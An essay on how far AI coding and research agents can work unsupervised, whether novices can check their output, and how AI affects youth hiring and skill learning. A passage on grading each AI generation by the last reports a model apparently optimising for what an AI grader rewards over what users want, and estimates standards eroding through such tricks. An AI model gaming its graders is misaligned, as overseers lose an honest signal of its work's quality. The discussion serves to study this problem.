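Anthropic's most striking example of AI working alone comes from a video for investors, which Willison transcribed in November. Moving Claude to a new family of computer chips used to take dozens of engineers several months. This year Mythos moved it to AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. Anthropic was selling shares when it made this claim, so it had an incentive to choose its best case. The job also suited an agent. Claude already ran on three other families of chips, so there was working software to adapt, and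 the engineers knew what a correct result looked like because the same model should behave the same way on any chip.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recently tested six of the newest models on its own staff's work. The work included more than programming, but the test shows what an employer gets from a model without special setup. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI ability.

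### Why some projects are easy and others are hard

In July 2025, Simon Willison, an independent programmer who has written about coding with AI for years, compared giving up programming because of language models to giving up carpentry because of the table saw (Willison, 2025). He still programs, but in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, he describes a much bigger change since then (Willison, 2026). He says that until November 2025 he had to correct Claude Code too often for it to clearly speed him up, but with Claude Opus 4.5 the first result was usually right.

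The next jump came in the summer with Fable 5. Willison found that it would keep working on almost any problem if he gave it a goal and suitable tools. When he asked it to fix a display fault in a web browser, it wrote its own program to take screenshots and check whether the fault had gone. This autumn he gave Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and it located the source of a beep to within about 40 centimetres.

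He dates another jump to September and October, when models learned to make good games. In September he had told an audience that designing a fun game still needed people. Then he told Opus 5.5 that his strategy game wasn't fun enough. It spent 12 hours playing and adjusting the game, and he found the new version deeply entertaining. Now he thinks Fable 5.2 can build any software a person can imagine and clearly describe, and he doubts he will ever go back to typing most of his code.

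METR's trial is a reason to distrust programmers' feelings about speed, but Willison also has published work as evidence. In three weeks in November, he released eight new versions of Datasette and LLM, two programs he maintains, with fixes for problems he had put off for years. He is far from a typical user, though, because he created both programs. He knew which problems were worth solving, could describe them exactly, and could tell when a solution was wrong.

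Cognition's engineers, who also work with agents every day and sell one, are less impressed. They write that agentic software engineering "remains far from solved", because models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints, and foresee the long-term effects of a change. People then have to step in. Cognition wrote this to introduce a benchmark that tests for these weaknesses, so it had a reason to stress them. But Goedecke rejects about 80% of what his agents produce, which suggests that these weaknesses aren't limited to Cognition's customers.

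One developer asked Claude Opus, for fun, to write an editor that finds every function in a Python file and shows which other functions use it. Opus produced 4,300 lines in under six hours. The prototype worked on the first try, and the developer kept asking for features without ever reading the code. Another project, a graphical program with its own animated windows and a database, had gone badly for a long time. Having used the same approach on both, the developer concluded that the kind of project matters much more than skill in directing the AI.

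The editor used one existing library to break Python code into its parts and another to display and edit text. The graphical program had to draw, scroll and animate everything itself. Its main difficulty was keeping the screen, the program's memory and the database consistent. If a user releases the mouse halfway through an animation and then presses "undo", all three have to return to the same earlier state, and a mistake appears only when somebody does those things in that order.

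This explanation of the difference comes partly from Opus, which the developer asked to compare the two programs. The developer worried that Opus might just have repeated what people usually say about the weaknesses of language models. A simpler explanation, which the developer doesn't consider, is that the two programs were held to different standards. The editor was a toy, and its maker never checked whether the code was well organised. The graphical program took a lot of effort partly because the developer insisted on a good structure. The editor might have taken much longer than six hours if it had been held to the same standard.

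The projects AI handles well are more alike in how the agent learns whether it has succeeded than in their size. Moving Claude to new chips, for example, was a large project and went quickly. An agent can see a browser fault in a screenshot or time a script to check whether it runs faster, and in FrontierCS 2 it has the researchers' own results to beat. It can therefore try, fail and try again many times without asking anyone.

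The hard projects depend on information that the agent doesn't have or doesn't look for. For example, nobody mentions that the phone app has the same bug as the website, or that the discount list exists so that receipts can use it. Naur would say that this information is part of the maintainers' theory of the program. The 16 developers in METR's trial had spent years acquiring theories of their own projects, which made them fast without AI and also made them notice more of the AI's mistakes.

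Willison's game is an awkward case because no program can measure fun. But he was its only judge, he could form an opinion after playing it for ten minutes, and it had no existing users to complain if everything changed. A bank's payment system has thousands of users, and its owners may not find out for two years that an agent has organised it badly. That difference will shrink somewhat as agents get better at reading old code and asking questions. But an agent can't wait two years for feedback while it works, so somebody has to predict how the code will age, and the benchmarks suggest that models are still mediocre at this.

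### Amodei's forecast in December 2026

In January, Amodei said AI was perhaps six to 12 months away from doing "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's job, and that period ends next month.

He was right about writing code at the companies that build AI, where models now write most of it. But he also forecast that AI would do the rest of the job, and the evidence is against that. "All" is wrong, since METR doubts that even Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research and development, which is largely software work at a company that has arranged its whole business around Claude. "Most" is also wrong if it means that AI completes most changes without help. At DeepMind, it completed about one in eight. On FrontierCode 2.0, the best model cleared a maintainer's blockers on roughly half of the tasks, and those tasks don't include meeting customers, handling failures in the middle of the night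 or deciding what to build.

An agent may do nearly all the work, measured in hours, and still depend on an engineer's expertise. Suppose an agent works for three days and an engineer spends 20 minutes correcting its course. If the engineer notices in that time that the agent has misunderstood the discount list, the three days of work are useful only because of the correction. Counting hours could justify "most", but Amodei wasn't talking about hours.

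Amodei was still closer than many people expected. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and the latest estimate of the longest horizon is about a work week. Progress on checkable tasks has been faster than an informed forecaster predicted, while the rest of the job has moved more slowly than Amodei thought it might. If DeepMind's 88% falls below half during 2027, his prediction will have been about a year early.

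## Whether anyone but an expert can check the results

Many people who accept that machines do most of the work still expect to need experts to check it, because they think only an expert can tell good output from bad. The strength of that argument depends on how much bad work the machines produce and how much better experts are at catching it. An engineer who spends 20 minutes correcting an agent's three days of work, for example, is worth her salary only if a lower-paid person would have missed the mistake.

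### An expert and a novice review the same code

An example with invented numbers shows how the quality of a model's work and the skill of its reviewer interact. Suppose a model writes 100 changes to a program, of which 50 are acceptable, and an expert and a novice each review all 100. Both pass 90% of the good changes, but the expert stops 90% of the bad ones and the novice only 60%. Later, a better model writes 90 acceptable changes out of 100, while both reviewers pass good changes and stop bad ones at the same rates as before.

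| Reviewer | Acceptable changes out of 100 | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Bad share of accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| Novice | 50 | 45 | 20 | 31% |
| Expert | 90 | 81 | 1 | about 1% |
| Novice | 90 | 81 | 4 | about 5% |

In general, if *g* is the share of changes that are acceptable, *a* the share of good changes that the reviewer passes, and *s* the share of bad ones that the reviewer stops, the bad share of accepted changes is

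(1 − *g*)(1 − *s*) / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *s*))

The novice's share of bad changes stays three to four times the expert's however good the model gets, but the expert prevents fewer bad changes as the model improves. With the weaker model, she keeps out 15 bad changes per hundred that the novice would have let through. With the better one, she keeps out three. If her review costs 50 pounds more per change than his, or 5,000 pounds per hundred, she is worth the money with the weaker model when a bad change does more than about 333 pounds of damage. That threshold rises to about 1,667 pounds with the better model, which produces 90 acceptable changes per hundred, and to nearly 17,000 pounds with a model that produces 99. The maker of a toy editor can drop the expert early, but a bank that might charge thousands of customers twice should keep her for much longer.

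Better models also write more. If the better model produces 1,000 changes in the time the weaker one took to produce 100, the novice lets through 40 bad changes instead of 20, even though bad changes have fallen from 31% to 5% of those the novice accepts.

Both of these reviewers also reject one good change in ten. When 99 changes out of 100 are acceptable, the expert rejects about ten good ones for every bad one she stops. A company might then do better to accept ordinary changes without review and have its experts check only the dangerous ones, but someone would have to know which ones were dangerous.

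The example's least realistic assumption is that each reviewer keeps catching the same share of mistakes as the model improves. A better model's remaining mistakes are probably subtler. If the expert stopped only 70% of them and the novice 20%, she would let through three of the ten bad changes and he would let through eight, so her advantage would grow from three to five. An AI reviewer could shrink her advantage. If it helped the novice stop 85% of bad changes while the expert stopped 90%, she would stop only one more than he did in every 200 changes reviewed.

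On hard work, the best of today's models meets the maintainers' blocking requirements on roughly half of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, and none of the six models Hong tested met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. How long experts are needed to check the results therefore depends partly on whether a machine can do the checking.

### Models as judges of arguments

The example assumes that somebody eventually finds out which changes were bad, because users of the software complain or the receipts come out wrong. For a philosophical argument, the nearest substitute is the considered opinion of several experts, so researchers test a model by comparing its judgements with theirs.

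*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* contains 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Human raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how successfully it attacks its target, and gave it an overall score. The premise is that philosophers who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can still often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good.

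One of the texts tries to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Both premises seem to state plain facts about her, and it follows from them that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she could believe anything. Three raters scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05. A better critique objects to the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The raters scored this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and called it insightful.

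A novice could easily make the same mistake, since the bad critique is short and clear and sounds right. But Opus 4 and the other models the researchers ranked date from 2025 or earlier, so their mistakes are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

To rank the models, the researchers compared critiques of the same text in pairs. When a model reversed the order given by the main rater, Emery Cooper, its penalty was the difference between her two scores. Preferring a critique she rated 0.05 to one she rated 1 therefore added a penalty of 0.95, while reversing critiques she rated 0.43 and 0.45 added only 0.02. The average penalty was 0.173 for random ratings and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model in the ranking.

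People did better than GPT-5 when the researchers compared whole sets of ratings. On 209 critiques, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by an average of 0.139, and GPT-5's by 0.208. The researchers concluded that the top models were beginning to get close to experts.

These scores may overstate the models' ability. Long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, and critiques by models are disproportionately weak, so a model could score fairly well by recognising a critique's style. The raters are also a small group who discuss their disagreements, so a model that agrees with them might not agree with the rest of the profession.

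### Choosing which research to do

Checkers sometimes have to judge a plan before anyone has carried it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for proposals in AI safety research, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

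The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in the scores. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

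With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 did only narrowly better than chance. Some of its errors came from the questions that Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals to answer. Judges were instructed not to reward a proposal for answering its question well. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points, so this problem is easier to fix than random guessing would be.

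The models' sensitivity to order looks harder to fix. Swapping the order of the two proposals could change the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points.

The human judgments aren't very reliable either. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time. They had 90 minutes for their first look at 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The 77% describes only the cases that people found clearest, though those should have been the easiest for the models too.

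Models do much better when an experiment can settle who was right. In *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human experts at designing experiments whose results the researchers could score. Hall and Myers found a similar split in political science in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026). The newest models' study designs were better than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but the models mostly failed to pick better questions.

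*IdeaTaste* (2026), which compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that people in the same fields went on to publish, found a different weakness. The proposals fell well short, and the models were better at finding the directions a field was pursuing than at turning them into concrete approaches. The two findings are compatible, because finding a question that a field already works on is easier than finding a better one.

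Comparing proposals with what people did next could also penalise a machine for an idea that everybody else had missed. To test this, the researchers asked experts to review proposals without telling them the source. The proposals that matched no human paper got the worst reviews.

When work has a numerical score, a novice can check the result as well as an expert can. But *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. For example, anyone can see that a script runs faster, but it takes some knowledge of the business to tell whether it needed to.

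### When the model doesn't know

A novice could rely on a model more safely if it declined to answer when it would otherwise be wrong, but models differ widely in how often they do this. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on a test of factual knowledge. Yet on the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of declining to answer. In late October, the firm put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

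Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on the other 40 at Astra's rate, it gives about 84 answers, 24 of them wrong. If the second guesses at Argon's rate, it gives about 62 answers, only one or two of them wrong. An expert might prefer the model that can answer more questions correctly, because she can discard its bad guesses. A novice can't, and should prefer the model that guesses less, even if it can answer somewhat fewer questions correctly.

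These are questions of fact, and a model that declines to guess a date might still present a bad argument with confidence. The rates also depend heavily on the test. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for the earlier GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and a version published later that day gave 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate.

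### Philosophers as judges

Philosophers' judgements also vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of an argument. In studies from 2012 and 2015, Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman presented moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and to other people. For example, someone who has just considered pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley may then be more critical of diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person.

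The order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else. In the first study, it also affected which general moral principles they endorsed afterwards. In the second, it had no less effect on philosophers who reported expertise on the specific issue or said they already had a stable opinion. Making participants wait and consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect.

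So a philosopher who marks an AI's essay on trolley cases by whether its verdict sounds right may be influenced by what he read just before. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested verdicts on cases, and a referee also has to find the flaw in an argument, as the raters did with Aunt Dahlia.

Experts may be steadier at judging arguments. In one test for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, several people rated the same 52 critiques, then discussed them in meetings for seven or eight hours. They settled nearly all their large disagreements, and even agreed closely on the strength of a critique whose conclusion some of them accepted and others rejected. One of the three disagreements that remained was about how compelling an imagined case was, the kind of judgement that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found unstable.

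Fatigue also affects judges. In a comment on Daily Nous, Matthew Braham describes marking 49 answers to one question from his ethics exam and having Claude mark them too. Claude first wrote model answers from his lecture scripts and drew up a marking scheme. Braham concluded that Claude had outperformed him. He had missed things, been lenient at some times and harsh at others, and been kinder to elegant handwriting. Claude applied the standard more evenly, and the standard came from his lectures, so in this small example the expert was still needed to set the test but not to mark it.

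If philosophers are less reliable than the expert in the invented example, it will be easier for a machine to match them, but harder for anyone to tell whether it has.

### Each generation graded by the last

Bentham's Bulldog describes a training plan that would need human experts only at the beginning. It relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. For example, many readers can see that Derek Parfit was a very good moral philosopher, though few of them could have written his books.

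Under the plan, human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to improve the systems until they were somewhat better than most philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it, and so on up an "escalating ladder".

Bentham's Bulldog says that the ability to recognise better work might run out at some level. They also say that better reasoning might not lead to one answer, if the ideal Kantian is no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. They suggest training several sets of AIs and trusting the conclusions on which the sets converge.

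Convergence would be weak evidence if every ladder started from the same human writing, because the systems could inherit the same mistakes. Shi and Haupt found that models that imitate philosophers already agree with one another more than real philosophers do.

The results from Baig and colleagues also count against the plan for now, because it needs graders that can recognise when work is better than their own. In that test, Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and newer, generally stronger models mostly couldn't tell which ones experienced researchers preferred.

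A system that learns from a grader may also learn tricks that earn high ratings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* uses the term "weak-to-strong supervision" for a weaker system overseeing a stronger one, and the ladder would repeat that arrangement at every step. If each generation kept 95% of the standard it inherited and replaced the rest with tricks that impress graders, only about 60% of the philosophers' original standard would remain after ten generations.

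Researchers could test the ladder in mathematics before trusting it in philosophy. Each generation would grade the next one's proofs without access to the proof checker Lean, and the researchers would then use Lean to check the grades. If the grades became less accurate after a few generations, nobody should trust the same method in fields that have no equivalent of Lean. If they stayed accurate, that would be good evidence that judging can improve step by step. The result might still not carry over to philosophy, because a wrong proof contains a definite error and a bad philosophical argument may not.

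### Methods that work on checkable questions

Bentham's Bulldog thinks another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is arguably the most promising. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways. Some might rely more on intuitions about particular cases, and others on simple general theories. The developers would find out which ways of reasoning did best in areas with checkable answers, such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then put philosophical questions to the systems that used them.

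Suppose one system sticks to a simple theory even when it clashes with intuitions about particular cases, and another gives up the theory. The first makes better forecasts, so the developers ask it whether to push the man off the footbridge in the trolley problem. It may well answer yes, because the simplest rule is to save as many people as possible. Its forecasting record is a good reason to think that simple theories predict events well, but a much weaker reason to think that morality is simple.

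Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the best ways of reasoning may differ between the two kinds of question. They also worry that starting intuitions could be wrong, but suggest that training a superintelligence might produce better intuitions than people have, because it should lack common human biases such as neglecting the scale of a problem that is hard to visualise.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether skill on checkable questions carries over to questions that can't be checked. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, models with more general ability were also better judges of arguments, which supports Shulman. But letting a model reason at length before answering sometimes improved its judgments and sometimes made them worse. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't generalise to philosophical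 questions. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance in TASTE despite being among the best models on general tests of agents. Shulman has far more capable systems in mind, so these results are only weak evidence of how those systems would perform.

A historical test might work better. Researchers could train models only on texts from before 1900, when scientists and philosophers still argued about whether atoms exist. They would select the way of reasoning that did best on questions whose answers people could check at the time, then see whether it also gave a better answer about atoms. But any such test has to use a question that somebody eventually settled, and the plan is meant for questions that may never be settled. A person would still have to judge whether doing well on settled questions is a reason to trust a system on the others.

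### Who wrote it as evidence

When readers can't fully check an argument, they look for other signs that it is worth their time, such as the author's expertise. Schwitzgebel calls these signs "evidence about evidence".

On Daily Nous, he argues that it isn't enough for an expert to approve a text that a model wrote. Approving finished sentences is much more passive than writing them, so the expert easily lets an imprecise word stand. Experts also choose words partly for reasons they aren't aware of. An expert might avoid a word in her own writing because it suggests a theory she rejects, without realizing that this is why, and then not notice the same word in a model's draft.

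A sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, as Schwitzgebel agrees, but a reader who hasn't checked an argument can still use authorship as evidence of its quality. Suppose that 30 out of 100 papers by experts are worth a week of study, compared with 10 out of 100 papers by AI. A reader with one free week should choose a paper by an expert. If she can check every step during that week, she will know whether the paper is any good, and the author's name gives her no further evidence. The name still matters if she has to take some steps on trust, such as a claim about Kant's German. Authorship is therefore most useful as evidence where the work is hardest to check, and almost useless for a proof that Lean has verified.

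Authorship can help only if readers know who the author was. Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's words, but argues that journals can't require human authorship without a public way to verify it. Journals would have to rely on pledges and editors' hunches. Editors would then tend to believe the authors they already trusted, and refereeing would no longer be anonymous.

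Braham gave his colleagues a quiz on telling AI text from human text, and they got between 53% and 66% right. Another reader, who got 75%, objected that the texts were hotel reviews, which are short and formulaic. Philosophy papers should be easier to tell apart, but even a moderate error rate weakens Schwitzgebel's evidence. If a reader sees equal numbers of expert and AI papers and identifies each kind correctly 60% of the time, 22% of the papers she attributes to experts repay study, compared with 18% of those she attributes to AI. If she knew for certain who wrote each paper, the figures would be 30% and 10%.

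### A human sponsor

In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that journals should judge papers by their quality and not by the process that produced them. They imagine a philosopher, Bob, who wakes up to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. Most people would say that a journal should publish it. Under their proposal, a journal could accept a paper by an AI if at least one person sponsored it, and would state who had vouched for it. The sponsor would read the paper, check its citations as carefully as if the paper were her own, and tell the journal that an AI wrote it.

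Schwitzgebel calls that kind of approval "passive after-the-fact assent" and gives it little weight. To prevent a flood of submissions, Eva and colleagues suggest several rules, including one under which anyone who sponsored an AI paper could not submit their own work to that journal for a year. This rule would partly answer Schwitzgebel, because few philosophers would accept the ban for a paper they had only skimmed.

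Another of their suggested rules is to require three sponsors. If each checks as well as the novice in the code example and they make their mistakes independently, all three would accept a bad paper only about 6% of the time (0.4³), compared with 10% for the expert. They would all accept a good paper only 73% of the time. But their mistakes wouldn't be independent. The critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise would probably fool most people who hadn't studied logic, and if all three sponsors accepted the same bad papers, the second and third would add nothing.

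The proposal therefore works best with expert sponsors, like the two logicians in Eva and colleagues' example. They want the sponsor to bear most of the responsibility for a bad paper, because nobody can expect editors and referees to know every source an AI might get wrong. They also want people involved so that AI philosophy doesn't drift into a vocabulary and concerns that human readers can't follow. If the escalating ladder worked, it might produce that kind of philosophy after a few generations, and even the best human expert would then be in the novice's position when she signed.

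## What is happening to jobs and to the training of new experts

A philosopher can vouch for an AI's paper only if she has learned to judge papers, and most people learn to judge work by producing it. If companies and universities stop paying people while they learn, a profession can die out even though its members are still better than the machines. Economists have good data on who gets hired, but researchers know much less about what beginners learn when AI does their first tasks for them.

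### Fewer young workers in the most exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a sample of records from the payroll company ADP, which serves American firms that employ over 26 million people. The three economists followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could take over. Their lab, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, puts software developers in the most exposed group.

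Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, employment in them would stand at 110% of its starting level instead of 89%. The shortfall is therefore

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

With data up to July 2025, the gap for young workers was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%. The gap for young workers came mostly from firms hiring fewer of them, not from dismissals.

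Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge. Employment of experienced workers did grow faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. Beginners have mostly codified knowledge, so their employment would suffer first.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 18 percentage points further in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The economists say they can't tell how much of this gap AI caused. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the gap to nine points. If the pandemic damaged young graduates' education, nine is probably closer to AI's true effect. But if AI is best at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of that effect, and 18 is closer.

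The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. They argue that employment then fell because firms had already stopped replacing people who left. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and then declined. But by November 2022 those jobs were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others. A correction should have stopped there, yet the decline continued for more than three years. That is a good argument against a temporary correction, but it doesn't rule out other lasting changes, such as the schooling that young people missed.

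The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national survey. From 2022 to 2024, it was about two points there and 13 in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. Many programmers work in those industries, so the result is probably more reliable for them than for the economy as a whole.

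### France and Canada

French economists found a similar split in hiring but no clear loss of jobs. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that firms that use AI intensively employ fewer people than other firms. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the jobs most exposed to AI, but departures from those jobs also fell, by 23%.

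Suppose a firm used to hire 30 young people a year and lose 30. With those two changes, it hires about 22 and loses about 23. Its headcount stays almost the same, but about eight fewer young people start work there each year.

Statistics Canada, however, studied labour force surveys up to August 2026 and found that hiring of young people fell further in the jobs least exposed to AI (CityNews, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026).

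| Country and age group | What the economists measured | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22–25 | Employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France, 21–29 | Permanent hires, November 2022 to March 2026 | −28% | −7.5% |
| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate, 2022 to August 2026 | −6% (3.2% to 3.0%) | −18% (4.0% to 3.3%) |

Tahsin Mehdi, one of the Canadian economists, told CityNews that American tariffs and sudden changes in immigration make it hard to isolate any effect of AI. The Canadian group also includes teenagers, many of whom look for work in shops and restaurants, so the fall in less exposed jobs may have little to do with graduates. Even so, the Canadian figures are a reason not to assume AI is to blame whenever a young person can't find work.

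### Software developers

The figures for programmers look worse than those for young workers in general. Polytechnique Insights' *AI and the workplace* reports that employment of young American software developers fell 20% from late 2022 to 2025. The French statistics office INSEE (2026) says that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in the United States and France while the industry's output has risen. By O'Reilly's arithmetic, this happens when output per programmer grows faster than demand for software.

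AI isn't the only possible reason for the fall in hiring. In Canada, the hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell by about a quarter between 2022 and 2026, from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so it had already halved before ChatGPT came out. Mehdi thinks firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then adjusted. The American estimate for young workers barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out all computer occupations, so it doesn't depend on programmers.

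None of these studies finds that experienced programmers are losing their jobs in large numbers. In July 2026 firms were still willing to employ people who already knew how to judge software, but were less willing than before to take on those who might learn to.

### Philosophers in demand

AI companies have begun to recruit philosophers. Steinbauer (2026), in *August/September 2026*, a news column in the magazine Philosophy Now, reports growing demand for their expertise in ethics, reasoning and AI safety. She cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures for 2024, when 5.1% of American philosophy graduates were unemployed, compared with 7% of computer science graduates.

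Those figures are weak evidence of demand for philosophical expertise, because they count a philosophy graduate who works in a bank or a café as employed. The difference between the two subjects is 19 people per thousand graduates who have a job or are looking for one. The figures also can't show how many philosophers AI companies hire or how many posts universities offer. Academic philosophers are too few to stand out in a payroll study of whole occupations.

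AI companies probably have few jobs for philosophers. A laboratory that hired 20 would have about as many as one of the large departments that Kaufman describes, which would do little for a profession that mostly earns its living by teaching. Some of the work may also be temporary, since the escalating ladder that Bentham's Bulldog describes would need human graders only at the beginning.

### What a beginner is worth to an employer

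Junior programmers used to do simple work that covered part of the cost of their training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the checkable tasks that gave firms a reason to hire beginners, while making experienced staff more productive.

Suppose a firm pays a beginner 50,000 pounds a year and gets 45,000 pounds' worth of routine fixes from her. Over three years it loses 15,000 pounds and gains an engineer who knows its systems. If an agent can do the same fixes for 5,000 pounds a year, her work saves the firm only 5,000 pounds a year, and training her for three years costs it 135,000. She may also leave for a competitor as soon as she is useful, so every firm would rather hire people another firm has trained.

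Polytechnique Insights argues that expertise stops passing from one generation to the next if young people can't acquire it in their first jobs. This could happen even if no machine matched the experts, because each firm would only be saving money by hiring fewer beginners.

The loss of experts would be slow, though. Imagine a country with 30,000 senior engineers who each work for 30 years after a ten-year apprenticeship, so that 1,000 retire every year and 1,000 beginners replace them. If firms start hiring 19% fewer beginners, the number of senior engineers stays the same for ten years, because earlier recruits are still finishing their apprenticeships. Ten years after that, the country has 28,100 senior engineers, a loss of about 6%. Even if firms hired no beginners, it would have 20,000 by then.

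If METR's time horizons kept growing at close to their recent rate, AI would probably reduce the need for senior engineers long before retirement reduced the supply. The risk of a shortage is greatest if AI stalls while it still needs expert supervision. Firms would then want senior engineers, having stopped training them ten years earlier, and training new ones would take another ten years.

Naur's account of how a program's theory spreads implies that understanding of a single program is easier to lose than a profession's expertise. If three engineers understand a bank's payment system and the bank hires nobody to work with them, it could lose that understanding when the last of them leaves, even if there are many good engineers elsewhere.

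### Learning with the answer available

Beginners who do get hired may learn less if AI does the tasks they would have practised on. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested this with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help available on request, then alone again. Their skill grew less when the help replaced their own reasoning. But participants chose when to ask for help, so part of the difference may come from weaker learners asking more often. The experiment also measured only short-term gains.

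Other experiments have had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled studies repeatedly find that AI help improves performance on the task at hand but leaves people's later ability without it unchanged or lower. The results vary a great deal with the design of the help, such as whether an AI tutor asks a student what she has tried or gives her the solution.

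The paper argues that existing data mostly record how people use skills they already have, and hardly record whether a new generation is acquiring them. It doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. The same gap exists in most of the evidence on programming. METR's trial in early 2025 measured experienced developers, who had learned to program before they could delegate the work to AI. Payroll records can show that a firm employs a 24-year-old, but not whether she could find a bug by herself.

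Competitive programming leaves better records, because contestants solve puzzles in public for years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website that doesn't enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked for a pattern in practice records that suggests AI is doing the practising. Ordinary users who showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly. There was no such link among users who had qualified for either of two elite competitions, the ICPC for university students or the International Olympiad in Informatics for school students.

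Among elite contestants who started after AI became available and reached the ICPC, larger shifts towards the pattern were even associated with better results in contests without AI. The researchers attribute this to selection. Contestants must show skill without help to qualify, so people who let AI replace their practice rarely get through, and those who remain are the ones who learned from it. Two programmers who hand in the same AI-assisted solution can therefore differ greatly in what they know, and a test without AI can reveal the difference.

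### Whether the lost skills are the ones experts will need

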